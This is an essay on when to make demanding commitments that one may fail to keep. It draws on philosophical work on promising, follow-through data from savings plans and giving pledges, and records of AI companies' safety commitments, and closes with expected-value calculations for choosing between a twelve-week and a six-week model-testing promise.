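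Baker adapts one of Louise's cases. Sarah is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. If she holds a lever down briefly, she will prevent an explosion that would kill everyone. But there is a spider on the lever, and although she could hold it down despite her fear, she would give up and run. If she presses the alarm and leaves, half the people will survive. A supervisor on the phone who knew all this should presumably tell her to press the alarm. Yet Sarah can't justify letting half her co-workers die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

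Some philosophers have doubted that a person can predict a choice while making it. Isaac Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains the idea with someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed. The thought "I'll probably stay here" can't sensibly count for or against staying. If she got up because of it, it would no longer be true. White accepts this, but it applies only to the choice she is making now. Suppose you are wondering whether to phone your mother on Mother's Day, and you know you would say something cruel. Whether to call and what to say are separate choices, so you can take the second into account when making the first. Decisions about what to promise nearly always have this form.

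But something predictable can still depend on your decisions. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes a *fatalistic attitude*, which means accepting that something doesn't depend on your decisions and planning around it. This attitude makes sense only for things your efforts can't affect, however certain or uncertain they are. If you have a 30 percent chance of developing a terminal illness and can do nothing to change that, you should be fatalistic about it even though you don't know what will happen. You shouldn't be fatalistic about marrying your partner, even if you are certain you will, because it still depends on your decision. So you can't tell from a low *p* whether a failure is a "can't" or a "won't", because even when a promiser is almost sure to fail, their own decisions may be the only obstacle.

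Baker thinks common sense is inconsistent about whether someone may do a lesser wrong to avoid freely doing a worse one. Bob has just lost a tennis match and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went to shake hands. He clearly has decisive reason to walk away, and we normally think people are justified in doing what they have decisive reason to do. But walking away is rude, and we also think nobody can excuse one wrong by pointing out that he would otherwise have freely done something worse. If Bob plans around his temper as he would around a wet court, he is treating part of himself as something external to him.

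Baker's preferred solution is to treat self-control as an imperfect skill. Strictly, Bob is free to do only what he would be sure to do if he tried, but in a looser sense he is free to do anything he would have a reasonable chance of doing. Advice should use the strict sense, so we should tell Bob to walk away. Blame can use the looser sense, because holding people responsible encourages them to improve their self-control. This would change our ordinary idea of freedom considerably, and Baker doesn't claim to have proved it. But it fits the kidnapper's case well, because the parents blame him for what he could have done but need to know what he will do.

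People can abuse self-prediction even when it is legitimate. White compares the Mother's Day caller, who sends an email instead, with Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he tells it today, when it will impress the popular crowd. Both may be right about themselves, and a simple expected value calculation might favour both choices. But the email limits the damage a bad temper would do, while Pierre only gets the benefits of betraying his friend sooner. He had already judged that those benefits didn't justify telling, and his prediction gives him no new reason to tell. White thinks the same would be true if Pierre told the secret to cheer someone up.

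A developer could reason like Pierre. Suppose it has promised to delay a model's release for safety tests, but expects to give in to commercial pressure within a month and so releases the model now. Its prediction may well be accurate, but releasing early doesn't protect anyone from its failure to keep the promise.

### Promising against the evidence

Many sincere promises are unlikely to be kept, but Marušić (2013) argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that they needn't be irresponsible. On his view, when doing something is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether we can rationally believe that we will. A smoker who promises her children that she will quit can therefore rationally believe that she will, even though many people who make that promise fail. If she looked up relapse rates to find out whether she would quit, she would be treating her decision as something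 to predict. According to White, Marušić calls this *epistemic evasion* and considers it a failure to take responsibility for what one does.

White disagrees. Someone who doubts that today's good resolution will last until Sunday is admitting only that she can't settle the matter now, not denying that she will be responsible for what she does then. This seems right, and it matters for promises because the person receiving the promise has to plan today.

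*What's wrong with promising to try?* (Marušić, 2017) gives another reason to distrust promises merely to try. When an act is entirely up to us, promising only to try makes a choice not to do it look like bad luck. Marušić also raises a dilemma that D'Cruz and Kalef describe. If trying includes resisting temptation, the promise to try goes against the evidence just as much as a promise to do the act would have. If it doesn't, the person has promised too little.

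In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman distinguishes promises by why they might not be kept. A permissible promise must be for a permissible end, not deceive, be made in good faith, and rest on a realistic view of one's own abilities. Suppose Old MacDonald promises his farm to his daughter, knowing that the government may seize the land for a highway. As long as she knows this too, he does nothing wrong, because he can be fully committed to giving her whatever he still has. Now suppose instead that his friends keep jeering at him for leaving a farm to a woman, and he suspects that he will give in and leave it to his son. Liberman concludes that this promise is impermissible, because either his commitment is too weak for good faith, or it is strong and he is unrealistic about himself.

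Liberman's rule permits tiny doubts, and how much more doubt it permits depends on how much the promise matters to the other person. Making a promise can also make you more likely to keep it. If you tell a running partner that you will finish a marathon together, your wish not to let her down may get you to the end. Liberman even allows that candidates should perhaps go on making doubtful campaign promises, since politicians who promised nothing might be harder to hold to account.

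Marušić and Liberman would probably disagree about the smoker. But it is fairly easy to separate the permissible cases from the reckless ones by looking at who would be harmed by failure. Her children would be disappointed if she failed, but they haven't given anything up by believing her, and the promise may help her quit. White describes a criminal, Green, who is standing outside a police station and knows that if he went in to confess, he would probably walk out again without a word. He may still have good reason to go in, because confessing matters a great deal and a failed attempt would do very little harm.

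A promise is reckless when its maker doubts her own will, keeps the doubt to herself, and lets someone give up an alternative they can't get back. Procrastinate's yes to the student is reckless for all three reasons. It would be less reckless if she told the student about her record and advised the student to keep another reviewer ready. A promiser should be just as candid about doubts over outside events, though these reflect less badly on her.

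Before giving up on a promise, a person can also try to remove the doubt that they will keep it. Liberman recounts that Carmen Trutanich, campaigning for City Attorney of Los Angeles in 2008, promised to serve his full term and to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar if he ran for another office before it ended. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and never bought the advertisement. He could have given the newspaper the money in 2008, with instructions to print the advertisement if he ran and refund him if he didn't.

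### Why a concession leaves the standard where it was

Suppose Procrastinate has done all this and still expects to fail, so she declines. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) explains why she would be wrong to conclude that no one could have asked more of her.

Estlund calls a requirement *concessive* if it applies only because someone is doing or will do something wrong. Procrastinate's requirement to decline is concessive, much like the possibilists' conditional obligation. Estlund adds that the full requirement, to accept the review and write it, has priority. If she meets it, the requirement to decline no longer applies, because there is no failure to make allowances for. If she declines, she still violates the full requirement.

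Estlund finds the same structure in Alan Dershowitz's argument about torture. Dershowitz opposed torture in general, but asked whether it would be better to require a warrant if officials were going to use torture anyway to stop a terrorist bomb. Even if a warrant would be better, officials would still be required not to torture anyone.

A concession can still be entirely right. Estlund insists that, given that Procrastinate won't write the review, she could do nothing more right than decline. But he also writes, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013), that her being right to make the concession "can hardly turn it into a non-concession".

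A standard can be useful even if nobody is going to meet it. Estlund argues, about social justice, that if we set the standard by what people will realistically do, there is no obvious place to stop. We could assume moderate or extreme selfishness, a little bigotry or a lot, and each assumption would give us a different standard. If we assumed however much we expected, we could never call the expected behaviour unjust. Likewise, a company that redefined its ideal commitment as whatever it expected to do would always live up to its ideals. Keeping the original standard also lets us see when a concession is no longer justified. If Procrastinate becomes reliable, she can no longer decline on the ground that she isn't.

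### When the promiser is an organisation

Procrastinate has to deal only with her later self, but in a company, different people may make a promise, pay for it, and keep or break it. If the board won't pay for a three-month safety test, the safety team can't run one, so the team is being honest when it says three months is impossible. The board is in the kidnapper's position if it says the same thing, because it could pay. This difference is easy to miss when a spokesperson uses "we" for the team in one sentence and for the board in the next.

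Individual directors might protest that none of them controls the result. Cohen considers a similar excuse from a member of a large band of kidnappers, who says the others would hold the child without him. He may be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but that doesn't justify what he does. Similarly, a director who votes to cut a test short can't justify her vote by saying the motion would have passed anyway, although a director who voted against it can fairly say she couldn't stop it.

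Refusals can also support each other. A safety team may decline to prepare a long test because the board won't wait for it, while the board won't wait because no test is ready. Estlund acknowledges a puzzle about any "ought" that covers the combined acts of several agents. In practice, someone needs to question the team and the board together, because each on its own can truthfully cite the other's behaviour.

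Today's directors can't make their successors' decisions, any more than they can make an investor's. But they have some influence over what their successors inherit, so they can usually do something about the risk that the next board will repeal a commitment.

### Sorting the obstacles

Anthropic's judgment in February 2026 that some of its policy's higher requirements would be very hard to meet alone could cover several kinds of obstacle. To sort the obstacles to any proposed commitment:

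1. Name the person or body that would make the commitment.
2. List the reasons for expecting a breach, and name whoever would be acting in each. "The test will get cut short" should become "the directors will cut the test short".
3. Ask whether each obstacle would remain if the promiser were determined to keep the commitment, both now and when the time came. If it wouldn't, it is *chosen by the speaker*.
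4. If it would remain, ask whose choice keeps it there. If it is nobody's, the obstacle is *physical*. If it is the choice of people who will later run the same organisation, the obstacle is *imposed by later colleagues*. Otherwise it is *imposed by others*.
5. Check whether the promiser helped to create the obstacle or could get rid of it by asking. As Cohen notes about inequality, the further back one looks, the more of the apparent limits turn out to be things that people chose.

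Suppose an AI company's board is considering a promise not to release any new model until an outside laboratory has tested it for twelve weeks. One director objects that "we'd never keep it", and the others ask why. The laboratory has enough trained staff for only two such tests this year, and nobody can train more people in time. An investor may withhold $400 million if a release is more than eight weeks late. A new board will take over in eighteen months and may repeal the promise. The directors also admit that they would vote to cut the test short if a rival released a similar model first.

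The labels depend on who is speaking:

| Obstacle | The board | The safety team | The investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few trained testers | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| The investor may withhold money | Imposed by others | Imposed by others | Chosen by the speaker |
| The next board may repeal the promise | Imposed by later colleagues | Imposed by later colleagues | Imposed by others |
| The present board would cut the test short | Chosen by the speaker | Imposed by others | Imposed by others |

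The shortage of testers limits the company to two fully tested models this year. If the board had planned three releases, it could still keep the promise by dropping the third, because that release is its own choice. The investor's clause is a real constraint, but if the board agreed to it last year and has never asked for an exception, it should ask before citing the clause as a reason to promise less. The directors can promise for their own term and say openly that their successors may change the policy.

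Unlike the rival's release, a vote to cut the test short would be the directors' own choice. If a firm decision today would settle how they vote later, they should make it and promise the twelve weeks. If nothing they could decide now would settle it, as in the securitist's version of Procrastinate, they may have to plan around the vote they expect to cast and promise, say, six weeks. They should then be willing to tell the people who will use the model, "We could test it for twelve weeks, but we expect that we would choose not to." If they can't bring themselves to say that, they should reconsider the vote before they shorten the test.

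## Estimate the chance of follow-through from the record

Directors who expect to cut a twelve-week test short are guessing about their own behavior and could be wrong in either direction. It is safer to start from what they, or people in a similar position, did after making similar promises. If Professor Procrastinate has agreed to ten reviews and written four, *p* for the next one is somewhere around 40 percent, however determined she feels. Most people don't have ten earlier promises of the same kind to count, so they have to use other people's records.

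### Savers who set their own penalties

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes a field experiment with a bank in the southern Philippines. Survey teams went door to door and recruited 913 people, nearly all women, who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. A bank marketer helped them write savings plans, each with a goal, a date three to six months away and a fixed instalment. The typical instalment was 150 pesos a week, and the typical household earned a little over 2,000.

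John offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that made the plan binding. Anyone who accepted also chose a penalty. If she fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned whatever was left. Of the 423 people who heard this offer, 114 accepted. Although they had picked their own goals and penalties, only 51 (45 percent) completed the plan. The other 63 defaulted, and most of them lost about a day's wage.

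Bad luck probably explains some of these defaults, but not most. If illness and lost jobs had been the main cause, people would have dropped out at a fairly steady rate, but 35 of the 63 never made another payment after the opening deposit. Emergencies of the kind people later reported affected about 3 percent of them per week, far too few to explain so many early dropouts.

John's preferred explanation is that people misjudged how large a penalty they needed. Suppose that saving costs someone C today and brings a benefit B later, and that on the day she gives later benefits only a fraction β of the weight she gives to money in her hand. She will then save only if the penalty D is large enough to make up the difference:

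D ≥ C − βB

If C is 100, B is 120 and β is 0.5, she needs a penalty of at least 40. If she believes her β is 0.8, she will think a penalty of 4 is enough, choose one close to it, and default. In John's model, even a slight overestimate of β leads to default, because people pick the smallest penalty they think will work. Eighty percent of the real clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

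The survey data partly support this account. People whose answers showed a bias towards the present, but who said they felt little temptation, were especially likely to sign up and then default. Those who admitted to strong temptation tended not to sign up, or chose higher penalties if they did. But only 22 percent of the defaulters showed a bias towards the present in the survey. Clients with little say over household money also defaulted more often, perhaps because setting cash aside every week caused arguments at home.

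A few weeks of payments would have considerably improved anyone's estimate of *p*. At signing, the best estimate for a client was 45 percent, but of the 61 clients who made more than five instalments, 51 (84 percent) finished. The early payments showed which clients were reliable, though they may not have made anyone more so.

John also collected follow-through rates from other studies of voluntary commitments, and rates well below half were common. Only 10 percent of savers who locked up their money until they reached a target amount reached it within a year. Among dieters who bet money on losing weight, 20 percent won, and 34 percent of smokers who staked their savings passed a nicotine test after six months. But 97 percent of data-entry workers met targets they had set themselves, when missing a target halved their pay for the day. John notes that those workers had chosen cautious targets.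 Because the rates range from 10 to 97 percent, a useful prediction has to be based on a much narrower group than "people who make commitments".

### A pledge for life

Savings plans last a few months. For a longer promise, the best published data come from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities for life. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to the percentage of pledgers who record any donation *t* years after pledging:

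P(t) = 27.8 + (59.4 − 27.8) × (1 − 0.48)^t

According to this formula, 59 percent give in the first year, 44 percent in the second and 36 percent in the third. The decline then slows, and after five years the figure is about 29 percent. As with the savers, most who stop do so early.

Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, however, so some of those with no recorded gifts may still be giving. About 65 percent of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded nothing in that year. When the organisation surveyed people with no recorded gifts, only about a tenth replied, and 28 of the 48 who did said they had given. If the people who didn't reply gave at the same rate as those who did, about 73 percent of all pledgers gave in 2023.

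Whitfield found this implausible and tried to reach 50 of the people who hadn't replied. All six who gave a figure said they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year. That suggests perhaps 5 percent of the pledgers without records gave, which lowers the overall follow-through rate from 73 percent to about 40 percent. The estimate therefore depends on what one assumes about people who don't reply. Six replies is a tiny sample, but the lower figure is more believable because people who have kept a promise are usually happier to say so.

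Even the lower figure is not quite *p*, because several of the six said that they had had no income, and so owed nothing, or that they meant to give later. In an online discussion of the evaluation, a Giving What We Can staff member wrote that the organisation has no reliable estimate of how many people are fulfilling the pledge. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that pledgers drop out faster than it had thought, but that people who first took a temporary trial pledge are much more likely to continue. Some of that difference must come from selection, since people who hated the trial presumably didn't go on to pledge for life.

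### What the audits of AI companies measured

AI developers have made fewer promises than savers and donors, and outsiders can see much less of what the companies do. The most detailed audit concerns the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These cover eight areas, including testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft, labelling AI-generated images and audio, and reporting publicly on safety.

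Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53 percent.

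| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

These scores don't measure *p*. Each question counts equally, although some require much more than others. Even a company that ignored its White House commitments would have scored some points. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but they would want to report that anyway to sell them. Labelling had the highest average score of any commitment, 92 percent, largely because companies that make no images or sound met it automatically.

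The scores are based on public disclosure, so they best measure how much a company has published and can also make it look worse than it is. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting model weights. Some may have excellent security but keep the details private so that thieves can't use them, and several hardly develop models of their own. Outside that area, Wang and colleagues were fairly generous. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

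Sixteen companies made the second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

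Some of them caught up later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluator METR, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Four more companies had signed by then, so at most 12 of 20 signatories, or 60 percent, had published a framework, which was the easiest part. Nobody has a comparable figure for the promise not to deploy, which doesn't restrict a company until one of its models crosses a threshold.

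Publishing a framework is also a low bar. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the documents' contents and calculated that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would reach 51 percent. That is almost three times the median, which implies a median of about 18 percent. A company that did everything in an 18 percent framework would have a perfect record of follow-through, so *p* should always be reported together with what the company promised.

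### Two promises that became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Computing power is AI companies' scarcest resource, so this was a serious offer.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

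The four years don't end until July 2027, and the announcement set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't in breach yet. But the people who were relying on the promise have left, and outsiders can't add up what the company has spent on alignment since. OpenAI also scored highest in the White House audit, which covered most of the same period, so a good average across 30 indicators is weak evidence about whether a company will keep one costly promise.

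Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up either limit.

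The government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which the government more often applies to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in their military work.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government relied on two separate laws, and the courts reached opposite results. A federal court in California blocked a wider ban on Claude, and in the summer of 2026 a judge there found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., first refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation and then, on September 25, upheld it by two votes to one.

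ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions. They noted that it admits building restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from contractors' military work, although other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

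The company kept its two limits when that was expensive, at least in that it refused to sign them away. Outsiders can't check everything the military did with Claude beforehand. In the same month, the company dropped its commitment to pause development. A single estimate of Anthropic's reliability would have predicted at most one of these decisions, so we have to estimate *p* for the particular promise as well as for the company.

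### What the kept promises had in common

Narrow promises seem to have been kept more often. Anthropic's limits named two uses, and a breach of either would have been fairly easy to describe. A much broader White House commitment asked companies to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI, and none of the sixteen companies met it.

Promises also seem more likely to be kept when the promiser can act alone. Anthropic only had to keep saying no. The Filipino savers needed their families to go along with the plan, and those with less say at home were more likely to default. OpenAI controlled its computing power, but the Superalignment team had to keep asking for its share while other teams wanted the same chips.

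The timing of the sacrifice probably matters too. Anthropic faced one decision on a set date, and most of the sacrifice followed soon after. When a promise spreads the sacrifice over four years, a company has many chances to fall a little short without any single shortfall seeming to break the promise. An early sacrifice is also evidence of follow-through, as it was with the savers, because anyone who has already made it is more likely to continue.

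Promises that outsiders can observe also tend to be kept more often, but the evidence is partly circular, because auditors who count only what companies disclose will always find that visible promises do better. The Seoul deadline is a more useful test, since anyone could see whether a framework was online. The commitment was also narrow, required few resources and was within each company's power. Many signatories still missed the deadline, so these features don't guarantee that a promise will be kept.

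The sample is very small, with a couple of dozen companies, two audits of promises that were mostly easy to keep, and two disputes that made the news because they were dramatic. Companies must have kept many difficult promises that no reporter noticed, and broken some without outsiders finding out. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affected follow-through. And Anthropic may have had other reasons to hold firm, such as its reputation with customers and its own staff.

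### From the record to a range

With evidence this thin, a precise figure for *p* would be misleading, but a rough estimate is still better than a hunch. One way to make it is as follows:

1. Write down what would count as keeping the promise, by what date, and who would be able to tell.
2. Choose a *reference class*, a group of past promises that resemble this one in what they demanded, who had to act and when the cost arrived. Resemblance in subject matters less. A promise to delay a product may have more in common with other costly delays than with other promises about AI.
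3. Count everyone who made the promise, including those who went silent. If the data have gaps, work out the rate twice, first treating the unknown cases as broken and then as kept.
4. Adjust for the incentives at the moment of cost. Ask what the promiser would gain that day by breaking the promise, who would notice, and what the promiser would lose.
5. State a range, and say what would change it.

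It is easy to fall back on a hunch at the fourth step. People will find reasons to adjust the estimate down if they want to promise less, or up if they want applause. It helps if someone with no stake in the answer makes the adjustment and writes it down before anyone works out which promise it favours.

For the board choosing between a twelve-week outside test and a six-week one, the nearest record is probably that of the Seoul promise. By the end of 2025, at most 60 percent of signatories had kept even its easiest part, which was to publish a document. Delaying a product is much harder, so the directors should start below 60 percent. The investor's clause and the temptation to match a rival's release are reasons to go lower still. One reason to go higher is that the laboratory would know if the directors cut the test short and could tell the public. A reasonable range for the twelve-week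 promise might be 15 to 40 percent.

The six-week test is within the investor's eight-week limit and leaves less time for a rival to release something first. The chance that the directors complete it might be 45 to 75 percent. Both ranges are judgments, and another careful person could easily set either one ten points higher or lower. But the ranges don't overlap, so the directors can be fairly confident that they are more likely to keep the shorter promise, even if they can't say how much more likely. If the ranges had overlapped heavily, the directors would have had little evidence that the shorter promise was more reliable, and should have looked for more before giving up six weeks of testing.

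## Compare the value of each commitment, kept and broken

The directors are more likely to complete the six-week test, but the twelve-week test would presumably do more good if they completed it. To choose which one to promise, they also need a rough value for each promise if they keep it and if they break it.

The usual way to combine chances and values is to multiply each possible result by its chance and add up the products. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls the total *expected goodness*. In his example, going west gives you a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20, which comes to 25 + 15 = 40, while going east would certainly save 30. You should go west. For a commitment, the sum is:

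value = p × (value if kept) + (1 − p) × (value if broken)

This comparison doesn't always favour caution. As Peter Singer points out in *Practical Ethics*, one certain unit of benefit is better than a 10 percent chance of five units, but a 50 percent chance of three units is better than one certain unit.

### The break-even point

Let making no commitment be worth 0. The ideal commitment is worth 100 if its maker keeps it and −20 if not, because people will have relied on it. The weaker one is worth 60 kept and −10 broken, and its maker has a 90 percent chance of keeping it. (All these numbers are invented.) The weaker commitment is then worth

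0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−10) = 53

The ideal is worth 100p − 20(1 − p), or 120p − 20. This is more than the weaker commitment's 53 only if p is above 73/120, or about 0.61. Someone with a 70 percent chance of keeping the ideal should therefore choose it, although they are three times as likely to break it as the weaker one. At 50 percent, the ideal is worth 40, which is less than the weaker commitment but still much better than nothing. Below about 17 percent, promising nothing is better than promising the ideal.

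In general, if W is the expected value of the weaker commitment, K the value of the ideal if kept and B its value if broken, the ideal wins when

p > (W − B) / (K − B)

The answer depends on how much harm a breach would do:

| Value of the ideal if broken | Chance of follow-through it needs to beat 53 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| −20 | 0.61 |
| −50 | 0.69 |
| −100 | 0.77 |
| −200 | 0.84 |
| −370 | 0.90 |

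The break-even point rises more slowly than one might expect as the harm from breaking the ideal commitment grows. Even if breaking it did as much harm as keeping it did good, a 77 percent chance of keeping it would be enough to match the weaker one. The ideal has to be as reliable as the weaker commitment only when breaking it would do 3.7 times as much harm as keeping it would do good. One example is a promise to finish a treatment that kills the patient if it stops halfway.

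With the same values, the directors' 45 to 75 percent chance makes the six-week promise worth between 21.5 and 42.5, and their 15 to 40 percent chance makes the twelve-week one worth between −2 and 28. These two ranges overlap, although the ranges of chances didn't. At the midpoints, the six-week promise is worth 32 and the twelve-week one 13, so the shorter promise is the better bet. If the directors have a 60 percent chance of completing six weeks, they would need a 43 percent chance of completing twelve to prefer the longer promise. Because 43 percent is just above the top of their range, they should try several sets of values before deciding, and should count what the test is worth to everyone it would protect, not only to the company.

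### What would have happened anyway

Keeping a weak promise may add little, because its maker might have done much of what it requires without promising anything. Suppose the company would have done some testing anyway, and that testing accounts for 50 points of both the 60 and the 100. Keeping the weaker commitment then adds only 10 points, and keeping the ideal adds 50. If a breach does as much harm as before, the weaker commitment is worth 9 − 1 = 8, and the ideal is worth more whenever p is above 0.4. A 50 percent chance of keeping the ideal, which wasn't enough before, is now enough.

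In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raise the same problem about treaties. They were answering scholars they call the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties despite little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control.

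Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. But orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes. States also choose which commitments to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating treaties they expect to break.

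They propose measuring the *depth of cooperation* instead, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some well-kept arms treaties required very little. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement that froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In the Mediterranean, governments reached a consensus on pollution by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

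A simple model shows why deeper treaties are harder to keep. Two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent agree to equal cuts. If either cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

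They don't conclude that shallow treaties are bad, and they concede that the evidence is mixed. Some arms treaties around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. But judging a treaty's depth always requires estimating what would have happened without it, and the Soviet Union's collapse makes that hard to estimate for these treaties. Still, anyone who defends a weak promise by citing its maker's good record should first ask how much the earlier promises required.

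### Failures that fall where they matter most

The simple sum assumes that a promise is worth the same whenever its maker keeps it. But a safety promise might apply in ten equally likely scenarios, nine mild and one severe. Keeping it would be worth 2 in each mild scenario and 82 in the severe one, for a total of 100. If its maker breaks it only in the severe scenario, they keep it 90 percent of the time but deliver only 18 percent of its value.

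Multiplying 0.9 by 100 would have suggested 90. The sum goes wrong because it treats follow-through and importance as unrelated. Written out properly, the average value delivered per scenario is

p × (average value) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far follow-through and importance rise and fall together. Here the average value is 10 and the covariance is −7.2, so the result is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 per scenario, or 18 in all. The practical remedy is to estimate *p* separately for each kind of scenario. A narrower commitment that applied only in the severe scenario, and that its maker had just a 50 percent chance of keeping there, would deliver 41. That is more than twice as much, from a promise with a far worse record.

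This pattern is probably common, because the pressure to break a commitment and the importance of keeping it often have the same cause. Downs and colleagues describe it in trade policy. Industries lobby hardest for protection during a recession or after a foreign competitor's breakthrough, when a politician may gain more by giving in than they lose with voters. Politicians know they will face such moments, so they agree to penalties large enough to prevent constant cheating but small enough to let them cheat when they badly want to. The compliance rate under this arrangement would be excellent over a decade with few such moments.

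The directors should worry about it too, because they expect to cut a test short if a rival releases a similar model first, and that may be when their staff have been working fastest and making the most mistakes.

### Promises that people half keep

The calculation also treats a breach as all or nothing, which can undervalue an ambitious promise. If the directors promise twelve weeks and stop after nine, they have broken their word but still tested the model for three weeks longer than the modest promise required. Suppose most breaches of the ideal are like this, and a breach is worth 40 on average instead of −20. The ideal then needs only about a 22 percent chance of follow-through to beat 53. If a typical breach were worth more than 53, the ideal would be the better choice however often its maker broke it.

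The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s may be an example. Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and also the one with the most compliance problems. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. But a navy that builds its cruisers 20 percent too large may still build less than it would have without a treaty. We can't tell from the number of violations whether a less ambitious treaty would have done better.

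A half-kept promise is sometimes worth nothing. Half a review might help the student a good deal, but half a bridge is useless, and a test that stops the day before its most important experiment may only give false comfort. So it helps to describe the most likely breach in a sentence or two before assigning it a value. For example, a company can't yet value its promise if it doesn't know whether it would stop at week one or week nine.

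### How the choice changes *p* and other people's promises

*p* depends partly on how a commitment is designed, and a well-chosen one can be both demanding and reliable. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. It had little success, with discharges from 3 to more than 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships wouldn't need to pump oily water overboard. The tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, but compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule wasn't weaker than the old one, so when an ideal commitment has a low *p*, it is worth looking for another version of it before lowering the demand.

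The choice also affects what others will promise. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* describes how cooperation on climate change can snowball when countries believe each other's pledges. If a rival copies a modest promise because it looks genuine, the promise may do twice as much good as its maker's conduct alone. An extravagant promise that fails in public may discourage others from making promises.

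But drawing people in is only useful if they then do something. Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength*, calls the 2015 agreement a lowest-common-denominator solution, but notes that its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, had binding targets and penalties and "failed out of the gate". *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024), which tested climate pledges among other mechanisms, gives some experimental support for pessimism about voluntary pledges. A modest promise can also give rivals an excuse to offer no more. The comparison should therefore include each commitment's effect on others, which can favor either the weaker commitment or the ideal one.

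### Judging a rule by what adopting it brings about

This arithmetic is based on the claim that we should judge a rule or commitment by what would happen if people adopted it, including their failures to keep it, rather than by what would happen if they followed it perfectly. Moral philosophers have argued over this claim at length.

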